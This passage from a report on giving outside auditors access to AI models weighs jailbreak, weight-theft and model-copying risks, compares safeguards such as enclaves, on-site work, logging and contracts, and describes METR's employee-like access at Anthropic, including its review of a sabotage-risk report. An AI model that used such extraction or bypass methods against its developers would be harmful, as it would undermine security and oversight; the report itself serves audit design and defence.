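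The "write" category covers both fine-tuning a private copy and altering the model that everyone uses. Hurel and colleagues describe manipulation as a lasting change that affects all later users. An auditor can't cause such a change by working on an isolated copy that the developer later deletes. The risks of safety bypass and use as a weapon, both rated high, are harder to avoid because the copy may still answer any harmful request the auditor sends.

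The high rating for jailbreaks through queries should be weighed against what attackers can already do. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public model, so giving an auditor the same access adds almost no risk. An auditor's access adds more risk before release, or when the developer has turned off the filters.

The matrix also rates knowledge of the training data as a high risk for rebuilding a model, but reading the model's internals as only a medium risk. This suggests a trade that could suit both companies and auditors. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that a company worried about trade secrets could give auditors deeper access to the model and less information about how it made the model.

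### What each safeguard stops

An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers prevents the kind of leak Meta suffered. The National Deep Inference Fabric already gives researchers this kind of access to open models. The interface can't stop an auditor from working out secrets from the results, so Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting access to what the task requires. For example, an auditor testing a probe may need its scores but not the thousands of activations used to compute them.

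Secure enclaves can protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. An enclave is a secure area of a chip whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. Cai and colleagues proposed using enclaves to certify which model a provider is running. Before an audit, both sides agree on a program and check the chip's certificate to confirm that the enclave is running it. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions, and only the agreed results come out. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and prevents the developer from training the model on the test questions.

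An enclave ensures that only the agreed program runs, but it doesn't stop that program from revealing too much. If the program returns every logit, the auditor can still measure the model's width. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations, in which the auditor may want to change the program every hour and both sides would have to approve each version. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that tools of this kind need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Speed may not be the main obstacle for enclaves, though. The one Cai and colleagues tested barely slowed a busy server, but they were checking a model's identity, not conducting a full audit.

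A low-tech alternative is for auditors to work in the company's building, on its computers. This leaves no remote connection for a thief to take over and makes it harder to carry files out. Other industries add document rooms, escorts and background checks. Auditors can still remember what they saw, and the company can watch them work.

Logging helps a developer notice misuse, though it doesn't prevent it. For instance, thousands of similar requests for logprobs could be an attempt to copy the output layer. But the log also contains the auditor's tests, so the developer can learn which questions to prepare for unless someone independent keeps the log or the tests run in an enclave.

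Expiring credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen login and stop auditors' accounts from staying open by accident. Hurel and colleagues give an example of such a theft from outside AI auditing. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot called Drift and used them to copy large amounts of customer data from Salesforce, a business software service. Because auditors need to repeat their tests months later, when their credentials may have expired, the developer has to be ready to issue new ones.

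Developers can vet auditors and bind them by contract. Background checks can exclude some people who would misuse a model without refusals. A contract can forbid the auditor from training another model on the replies, require them to destroy data afterwards, and set a deadline for reporting dangerous discoveries. It can also protect auditors from legal action over good-faith research. None of this physically stops a leak, and a lawsuit can't retrieve published weights, so contracts work best for valuable information whose leak would not be catastrophic.

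Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical safeguards they list, and treat most of the procedures and all the contract terms as shared duties. Their plan would therefore make access safer but do little about the complaint that audits take up developers' time.

### A team inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a practical test of on-site access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

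METR had previously depended more on what Anthropic chose to send it. In 2025, METR reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude models and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, only some of which METR had seen. METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

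METR spent more than 11 weeks on the next, much deeper assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

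This gave METR enough evidence to challenge Anthropic on whether its July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

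The public can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Unlike the GPT-5 redactions, these cover evidence central to the conclusions.

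Anthropic did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, which is much better than undisclosed redactions. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

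METR's arrangement with Anthropic has not yet shown how to give outsiders safe access to a model's internals. METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and it mainly examined company records rather than activations. Its staff can use some of Anthropic's internal tools, which may later make it possible to audit a model's internals. Anthropic grants this access voluntarily and could end it.

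Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic could make METR's findings more repeatable, without publishing its secrets, by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator, who would reach a conclusion before reading METR's.
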